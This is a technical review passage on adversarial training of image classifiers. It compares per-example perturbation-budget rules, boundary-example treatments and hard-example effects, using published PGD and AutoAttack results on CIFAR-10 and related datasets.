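In Cheng and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a Wide ResNet had 93.48% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.38% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. Those figures would have been far ahead of other methods at the time. But robust accuracy fell to 61.88% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to raise a wrong class's score above the correct class's instead of maximising the usual loss. A variant that added a similar score-based term to the training loss had 71.67% robust accuracy under this attack and 89.61% clean accuracy.

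Such a large difference between two attacks suggests that PGD was missing many failures. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, tested several methods with AutoAttack, all on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-5:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customized adversarial training | 93.31 | 66.11 | 16.76 |
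| MMA training | 87.40 | 54.50 | 42.36 |
| TRADES | 82.59 | 55.50 | 50.63 |

Customized adversarial training loses 49 points between the two attacks, compared with 12 for MMA training and 5 for TRADES. Ye and colleagues used public code that seems to be someone else's reimplementation, so the original networks might have done somewhat better. But clean accuracy is almost the same as in the original paper, and small differences in code are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

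The result resembles Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at a fixed 1/255, which had almost the same clean accuracy and 7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Customized training does somewhat better, though with a larger network, and that network is still far from resisting most attacks at 8/255.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the training attacks are too weak because the altered images barely cross the decision boundary. That cannot be the full explanation, since MMA training also stops near the boundary and keeps 42% accuracy. The soft labels are another likely cause. Training on them keeps the network's class scores close together, which could give PGD poor gradients even though small perturbations can still change the predicted class. Nobody has separated the two effects by running AutoAttack on a version with individual budgets and ordinary labels.

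Cheng and colleagues checked for false robustness in two ways. Increasing PGD to as many as 500 steps lowered accuracy by only about two points, but more steps don't help an attack much if the gradients point the wrong way. The network also did well against altered images made to fool an undefended network, as most adversarially trained networks do.

### Setting the budget from the network's confidence

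A method can also avoid searching altogether. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, calculate each budget from the probabilities that the network gives the unaltered image:

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,\exp\!\Big(\alpha\,\big(p_y-\max_{k\ne y}p_k\big)\Big)$$

The difference in brackets is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. With α = 0.58, an image with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 for these classes gets a budget of 13.1/255, and one with 0.30 and 0.50 gets 7.1/255. The rule needs one extra forward pass but no stored budgets.

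They reason that an attack of fixed size raises the loss less on images that the network classifies confidently. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which are small when the loss is already low. A larger budget makes up for this and gives a more useful training example. The formula does not cap the budget at the decision boundary, so many altered images can lie well beyond it.

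A second version replaces the confidence difference with a kind of standard deviation, which measures how far all the class probabilities are from that of the correct class. It never sets a budget below 8/255. Oddly, with ten classes and α = 0.62, it gives a larger budget to an image that the network confidently misclassifies (9.7/255) than to one on which the network is completely undecided (8/255).

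For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the first version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.95% to 49.96% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.10% to 83.78%. With TRADES, it raised robust accuracy from 48.96% to 50.73% and clean accuracy from 82.65% to 82.89%. It also improved results on other datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, where it raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by 2.4 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points.

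However, the method also schedules the budget, giving every image 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and applying individual budgets only after that. Fakorede and colleagues varied α for a WideResNet-34-10, and their results help separate the effect of the schedule from that of the individual budgets. The ranges below are the smallest and largest budgets the formula allows, in units of 1/255.

| Training | Possible budgets | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
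| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, no early phase | 8 | 86.21 | 51.92 |
| α = 0.1 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 88.93 | 51.67 |
| α = 0.3 | 5.9 to 10.8 | 88.29 | 52.58 |
| α = 0.58 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 86.82 | 54.16 |
| α = 1.2 | 2.4 to 26.6 | 83.75 | 53.50 |
| α = 0.58, no early phase | 4.5 to 14.3 | 84.39 | 53.87 |

At α = 0.1, all the later budgets are close to 8/255, so the main difference from fixed training is the early phase at 4/255. Clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than with fixed training, and robust accuracy is almost unchanged, so the schedule seems to provide most of the method's clean accuracy. Increasing α from 0.1 to 0.58 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points.

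Gowal and colleagues' results at 9.6/255 suggest that a larger budget for every image might produce a similar trade-off. Raising α also raises the average budget, because most training images are correctly classified. Fakorede and colleagues did not train a network at 4/255 and then at a uniform 10 or 12/255, so their results don't show that the benefit comes from giving images different budgets.

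### Measuring how far an attack crosses the boundary

A successful attack may only just change the predicted class, or it may make the network very confident in the wrong one. Data-adaptive adversarial training, which Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, introduced in 2022, uses this difference to set the next budget. It adds a second classifier to the network's internal features and trains it only on unaltered images. After each attack, this classifier measures how far the altered image has crossed the boundary:

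$$s_i=\max_k p_k(x_i')-p_{y}(x_i'),\qquad \varepsilon_i\leftarrow\min\left(\varepsilon_{\max},\ \frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

Here x′ is the altered image, and ρ is the amount of crossing that the method allows. Suppose an image has a budget of 6/255, and the second classifier gives 0.55 to a wrong class and 0.30 to the correct one, so s is 0.25. The next budget is 1.2/255 with ρ = 0.05 and 7.2/255 with ρ = 0.3. If the second classifier still labels the altered image correctly, s is zero and the budget returns to the cap. Budgets can therefore change much faster than in instance adaptive training, where a drop from 6/255 to 1.2/255 would take at least 26 epochs.

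The second classifier learns only from unaltered images because Yang and Xu want to measure crossings of a decision boundary that adversarial training has not moved. But it uses features from the adversarially trained network, so adversarial training still influences its boundary.

The method starts with ρ = 0.05 and raises it to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 84.66% with a fixed budget to 88.31%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 43.66% to 44.32%. The robustness gain is small, but there is no sign of the collapse seen with customized adversarial training. Adding the method to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6.

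The cap in these experiments was about 8/255. Raising it by a quarter lowered clean accuracy from 88.31% to 86.93% and raised robust accuracy under PGD from 48.89% to 51.72%. Yang and Xu take this to mean that the most useful perturbations for some images lie outside the usual ball. One would also expect this trade-off from a moderately larger fixed budget.

The interpolation method of Ye and colleagues uses a similar measure but adjusts the altered image immediately instead of waiting for the next epoch. It runs PGD once at a global cap, then searches the straight line between the original and altered images for the point where the network's output for a wrong class exceeds its output for the correct class by a set margin, initially 0.05. The search halves the interval three times, which divides the line into eighths, so with a cap of 8/255 the resulting budget is a multiple of 1/255. If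 the image at the cap does not reach the margin, the method uses that image unchanged.

The global cap rises from zero to 10/255 over 70 epochs, then drops to 8/255 for the last 30. The method was designed for datasets with few labels. For an unlabelled image, the program measures the crossing using class probabilities from another network instead of the correct label. The search needs only forward passes, and training time per epoch rose by about 6% in these experiments.

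The training loss is similar to that of TRADES, but the penalty uses both the interpolated image and the original PGD image, with weights of 40% and 60% on CIFAR-10. Giving the interpolated image more weight raised clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, but accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at 40%. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that images close to the boundary are too weak to prepare a network for stronger attacks.

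When all the labels were available, adding the method to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 82.59% to 84.65% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.63% to 50.99%.

### Trimming the distance to the boundary

*Blind Adversarial Training* (Xie, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) sets no budget in advance. It first runs DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. It then averages the lengths of these changes, reduces any longer ones to the average, and multiplies all the lengths by 0.9. If the lengths for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 12, the average is 6 and the final budgets are 1.8, 3.6, 5.4 and 5.4. The reduction limits the effect of failed searches that return very long changes, and the scaling keeps the altered images on the correct side of the boundary.

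On CIFAR-10, the small network FitNet-4 trained with per-example budgets reached 85.8% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.03. Training with a fixed budget of 0.024 gave 84.0% and 46.6%. The attack was clearly weak, because the undefended network kept 39.5% accuracy, while other undefended networks in this literature score close to zero at that budget.

On MNIST, where the attack reduced the undefended network to 0.5% at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, the method did much worse than fixed training at 0.3:

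| Training on MNIST | Clean | Test 0.1 | Test 0.2 | Test 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 0.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 93.8 |
| Blind | 98.5 | 95.6 | 72.6 | 5.8 |

DeepFool measures distance in the ℓ2 norm here, while these tests use ℓ∞, which puts the blind method at a disadvantage. But the results also show the risk of letting the current margins set the budget. If every training image stays short of the boundary, training does less to move the boundary further out. Xie and colleagues found that shorter perturbations raised clean accuracy on MNIST and lowered average robustness, the same trade-off as with a smaller fixed budget.

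### One budget for each class

Budgets can also vary by class instead of by image. Fakorede and colleagues note that adversarial training works much better for some classes than for others. They cite *CFA* (Wei et al., 2023), which calibrates adversarial training for each class to make robustness fairer.

A class budget is easier to estimate than an individual one because errors on single images largely average out over the thousands of images in a class. A few successful attacks on one image also cannot drive the class budget to zero. However, a clear image of a bird gets the same budget as an ambiguous one. Class budgets therefore account for differences in difficulty between classes, such as birds and trucks, but not for a particular bird image that is close to the deer class, which is the case that motivated instance adaptive training.

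### Comparing the rules

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at about 8/255. Where there are two figures, the first is for the fixed-budget baseline and the second for the method.

| Method | Signal | Extra cost | Clean | Robust | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance adaptive, ResNet-18 | Success of PGD at two budgets | One or two more PGD attacks | 83.20 → 87.26 | 42.36 → 41.16 | PGD, 1,000 steps |
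| Customized, WideResNet-28-5 | Success of the training attack | Almost none | 93.31 | 16.76 | AutoAttack |
| Vulnerability-weighted, ResNet-18 | Confidence on the unaltered image | One forward pass | 84.10 → 83.78 | 47.95 → 49.96 | AutoAttack |
| Data-adaptive, ResNet-18 | How far the altered image crosses the boundary | A second classifier | 84.66 → 88.31 | 43.66 → 44.32 | AutoAttack |
| Interpolation with TRADES, WideResNet-28-5 | The same, measured along a line | Three forward passes | 82.59 → 84.65 | 50.63 → 50.99 | AutoAttack |
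| Blind, FitNet-4 | Distance found by DeepFool | DeepFool replaces PGD | 84.0 → 85.8 | 46.6 → 46.8 | PGD, 20 steps |

The robust accuracies are hard to compare between rows. A ResNet-18 trained with a fixed budget reaches 47.95% under AutoAttack in Fakorede and colleagues' experiments but 43.66% in Yang and Xu's, and this difference is about twice the largest AutoAttack gain in the table. Comparisons within a row are more useful, but the table lacks the smaller fixed budgets needed to draw a frontier. Yang and Xu also trained networks at fixed budgets of about 2, 4 and 6/255, but compared their robustness only under a single-step attack.

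A 3.7-point rise in clean accuracy with no loss under AutoAttack would still be hard to match by lowering a fixed budget, because Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost at least one point under AutoAttack for each clean point it gained that way. But data-adaptive training also allows stronger attacks late in training, so it includes a schedule too. Results from the α = 0.1 network suggest that a schedule can produce a similar gain without individual budgets.

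Ye and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10, with labels for only 8% of the training images. The figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.31 points for clean accuracy and 0.22 points for accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Global cap | Clean, cap only | Clean, with interpolation | AutoAttack, cap only | AutoAttack, with interpolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
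| Constant 8/255 | 82.65 | 82.78 | 50.68 | 50.90 |
| Linear ramp to 8/255 over 60 epochs | 83.28 | 83.85 | 50.66 | 50.52 |
| Ramp to 10/255, then 8/255 | 82.54 | 83.31 | 50.85 | 51.21 |

With a constant cap, individual budgets add 0.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, about as much as results vary between runs. When the cap follows one of the two ramps, they add 0.6 or 0.8 points of clean accuracy, while robust accuracy falls by 0.1 points with one ramp and rises by 0.4 with the other. The method still gives most of the penalty's weight to images altered up to the full cap, so a rule that used only individual budgets might have a larger effect in either direction.

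## Whether examples near the boundary need the full budget

Most per-example rules give a smaller budget to training images whose predicted label an attack can easily flip. Other methods give those images more weight in the training loss, because they are the most vulnerable. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the right treatment of these boundary examples as an open question and reports an experiment on how much their budget matters.

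The case for a smaller budget is that an attack at 8/255 can push an image that is 0.5/255 from the decision boundary far into the region of another class. To fit the altered copy, the network has to bend its boundary around that one image, and the more complicated boundary may misclassify new images. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* calls large budgets "extremely unreasonable" for such examples. If this is right, shrinking their budgets should raise clean accuracy with little loss of robustness.

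GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) gives more weight to images that PGD can make the network misclassify in fewer steps. A related method, MAIL, sets the weights from the network's class probabilities. If examples near the boundary are as important for robustness as these methods assume, weakening the attack on them should make the network noticeably less robust.

Weight and budget are separate settings, so a method can combine a small budget with a large weight. MMA training comes close because it uses small budgets near the boundary but concentrates on vulnerable images.

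Published results don't settle the question. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) lists accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. GAIRAT reaches 41.8%, MAIL 43.3% and MMA training 43.1%, while fixed-budget training with averaged weights reaches 52.65%. These methods differ in many other ways, so an experiment that changes only the budget is more informative.

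### Cutting the budget on either side of a threshold

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a budget of 8/255, but left misclassified images unaltered, as MMA training does. They counted a correctly classified image as a boundary example if an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget, could change the prediction. In separate runs, they cut the budget to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary examples or for all the other correctly classified images.

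Wang and colleagues found that cutting the budget of boundary examples left robustness almost unchanged, while cutting the budget of the other images greatly reduced it. A suitable small budget for the boundary examples also raised clean accuracy. They conclude that changing the budgets or weights of certain boundary examples matters little for robustness. They show the results only as graphs and do not state what share of images counted as boundary examples.

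Hou and Liu's results give a rough estimate of that share. Each share below is the drop in accuracy of their ResNet-18, trained at 8/255, between clean images and the given test budget. The first row is estimated by linear interpolation between the accuracies at 0 and 1/255.

| Threshold | Correctly classified test images with smaller margins |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8/255 | about 3% |
| 2/255 | 8% |
| 4/255 | 18% |
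| 8/255 | 41% |

A threshold of 0.8/255 therefore covers only about 3% of test images, while about 81% are classified correctly with larger margins. The share among training images probably starts higher and ends lower, because the network fits those images more closely as training continues. If the group is this small, cutting the budget for any 3% of images might leave robustness almost unchanged. A run with reduced budgets for a random group of the same size would test this, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

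The other half of the comparison is also less surprising than it looks, because training with a budget of 0.8/255 for most images resembles fixed training at a very small budget. Hou and Liu's network trained at 1/255 had only 20.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

The group of boundary examples can grow during training. Hou and Liu's ordinary network classified about 37% of test images correctly but with margins below 1/255. If the program reselects boundary examples as the network changes, a network that is losing robustness will have many of them and train on them all at the full 8/255. Robustness still fell sharply in these runs, which suggests that strong attacks on the most vulnerable images can't replace strong attacks on the rest.

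The full budget may also bring little benefit near the boundary. By Ding and colleagues' theorem, training with a budget larger than an image's margin may not increase that margin. Even if the margin grew from 0.5/255 to 3/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 would not change. Tests at smaller budgets could therefore reveal an effect that a test at 8/255 would miss.

The experiment doesn't cover images with margins between 0.8/255 and 8/255, which make up about 38% of test images by the same estimate. Instance adaptive training and MMA training also shrink the budgets for many of these images. The result supports a very small budget for the most vulnerable correctly classified examples, but not a smaller budget for every image whose predicted class the full attack can change.

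### The method's fixed reduced budget

Wang and colleagues turned the finding into a method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training, with a simple rule for each image's budget:

$$\varepsilon_i=\begin{cases}\eta\,\varepsilon & \text{if an attack of size } \eta\varepsilon \text{ makes the network wrong}\\[3pt] \varepsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With η = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, an image with a margin of 0.7/255 gets a budget of 0.8/255, while one with a margin of 0.9/255 gets the full 8/255. MMA training would give the same images budgets close to 0.7/255 and 0.9/255. Wang and colleagues prefer a fixed reduced budget because they think the network can learn small perturbations as patterns, while large ones near the boundary act as noise.

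The number η sets both the threshold and the reduced budget, so it has no effect on correctly classified images at η = 0, where none of them counts as a boundary example, or at η = 1, where the reduced budget equals the full one. Wang and colleagues report that a suitable value in between improves both clean and robust accuracy. They used 0.1 throughout and suggest that the best value may depend on the number of classes.

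The rule also applies to images the network already misclassifies, because the training loss checks only whether the network is wrong after the weak attack. Hou and Liu's network misclassified 16% of test images without any attack, about five times the estimated number of boundary examples. Much of the rule's effect could therefore come from weaker attacks on misclassified images, which the controlled experiment left unaltered in every run.

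The method also adds a regulariser. The program makes two versions of an image by random cropping and flipping, attacks both, and blends the altered versions. It then trains the network to give the blend the same mixture of predictions that it gives the unaltered versions:

$$f_\theta\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big)\approx\lambda f_\theta(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f_\theta(\ddot x)$$

Here ẋ and ẍ are the two versions, primes mark the altered copies, and λ is the first version's share of the blend. If the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 on the unaltered versions, the target for an equal blend is 0.8.

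This regulariser attacks every correctly classified image at the full 8/255, including boundary examples. For strongly altered copies of boundary examples, it replaces the original hard label with a softer target. Because the network still trains on these copies, the results can't show that it would do equally well without strong attacks near the boundary.

### Separating the budget from the regulariser

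In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues added the reduced budget and the regulariser separately and reported that each improved both clean and robust accuracy. They also give these results only as a graph. The robustness gain from the reduced budget seems to conflict with the first experiment, where reducing the budget changed almost nothing. One possible explanation is that the ablation also reduced the attacks on misclassified images.

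The main results include a partial comparison with an earlier method, consistency training (Cons-AT). Cons-AT also attacks two versions of each image and penalises differences between the predictions, but it keeps the full budget for every example. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Fixed budget | Consistency training | Robust Alignment |
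| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 |
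| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 |

The full method still beats fixed-budget training under AutoAttack and on the larger network, by 0.5 to 1.3 points of robust accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gain falls from 2.7 points under ten-step PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack. Compared with consistency training, the full method gains only 0.1 to 0.9 points of robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is lower in two of the six rows. The two methods also use different regularisers, so the reduced budget may contribute less than this.

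The controlled experiment covers only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The results for larger networks show that the complete method works there, but not that the budgets of boundary examples matter as little as they do for ResNet-18.

### Successful attacks that change the output less

Wang and Liu had earlier questioned whether networks fail on hard examples because they haven't learned them well enough. They measured how much an attack changed a network's class scores by taking the mean squared difference between the scores for the original and altered images. In a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, twenty-step PGD changed the scores less when the network misclassified the altered image than when it still classified it correctly. They saw similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with other networks.

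They conclude that adversarial training has learned these failures too well. They argue that it has pushed the network to ignore the perturbation, leaving it without the information it needs to move the boundary further away. If so, giving such examples more weight would make the problem worse.

A simpler explanation is that images near the boundary need only a small change to cross it. Suppose a network scores a picture of a cat 2.0 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog". An attack that lowers the cat score by 0.3 and raises the dog score by 0.3 makes them 1.7 and 1.9, so the network misclassifies the picture. If another cat picture has scores of 6.0 and 1.0, an attack that moves each score by 1.0 leaves them at 5.0 and 2.0, and the picture is still classified correctly. The misclassified picture is the one whose scores changed less, but that doesn't mean the network has learned it better.

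The measurement also counts images that the network misclassified before the attack. A ResNet-18 trained in the same way had 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% under twenty-step PGD, so such images make up about a third of its failures. Wang and Liu found larger changes in the failures when they tested ordinary networks with random noise, but both the attack and the training differed.

Their remedy, Robust Perception Adversarial Training, penalises a network if its scores don't change steadily along the perturbation. An image with half the perturbation should have scores halfway between those of the unaltered and fully altered images. The method attacks every example at the full budget, which makes it a useful comparison for Robust Alignment. Both papers report the same baseline figures for ResNet-18:

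| Dataset | Robust Alignment | Consistency training with Robust Perception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.69 / 47.94 | 84.12 / 48.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 60.33 / 26.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.77 / 17.88 | 49.74 / 18.84 |

The combination with the full budget has higher accuracy on clean examples and under AutoAttack on all three datasets. Gains of this size therefore do not require a reduced budget for boundary examples, although reducing it might further improve the full-budget combination.

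### Hard examples and overfitting

Other evidence concerns hard examples, which only partly overlap with boundary examples. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranks images by their average loss under attack across all epochs. Many of the hardest images are ambiguous or mislabelled. The network may misclassify them for much of training, in which case they would not count as boundary examples in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

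A ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 on only the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images did not lose robust test accuracy late in training. Training on only the 10,000 hardest failed, with severe overfitting. In a run on the full dataset, the network fitted the easy images first. Later, the loss on the hardest images began to fall quickly while robust test error rose.

A larger budget seems to make the problem with hard examples worse. Liu and colleagues trained one network on the hardest images and another on the easiest, then estimated an upper bound on how fast each network's output can change with its input. The bound for the network trained on the hardest images was 12 times as high as the other's at a budget of 2/255, and 39 times as high at 8/255. They also prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian data, the gap in robust error between training on hard and easy examples grows with the budget ε.

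Researchers found that instance adaptive training gives hard images smaller budgets, and they argue that this is how it limits overfitting. They also tested the opposite of GAIRAT's weighting by giving hard images less weight in a faster form of adversarial training. This reached 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.48% listed on RobustBench for the original method. GAIRAT later proved vulnerable to attacks adapted to it.

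Removing hard examples altogether can also increase robustness, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often the network got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest, a fifth of the training set, raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%, so the gain can't come simply from having fewer images. The hard group they removed is much larger than the estimated 3% near the boundary.

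A further test by Lee and colleagues suggests that networks memorise the hardest images. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images reached nearly 100% when they were in the training set, but was about zero when they were left out. Giving these images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, but it lowered clean accuracy.

Hard examples can still be useful. Liu and colleagues found that adding progressively harder images improved robustness if they stopped training before overfitting set in. Lee and colleagues found that removing images improved robustness, but that removing more than about a fifth of them began to undo the gain. The gain was also smaller at smaller training budgets.

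Weaker training on these examples may preserve more of their value than removing them does. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) tries to recover clean accuracy without losing much robustness. It stops an attack as soon as the prediction changes, and uses the resulting image in place of the unaltered one in a regularisation term. Lee and colleagues found that softening the labels of hard examples alone raised robust accuracy about as much as removing those examples, with only a slight loss of clean accuracy.
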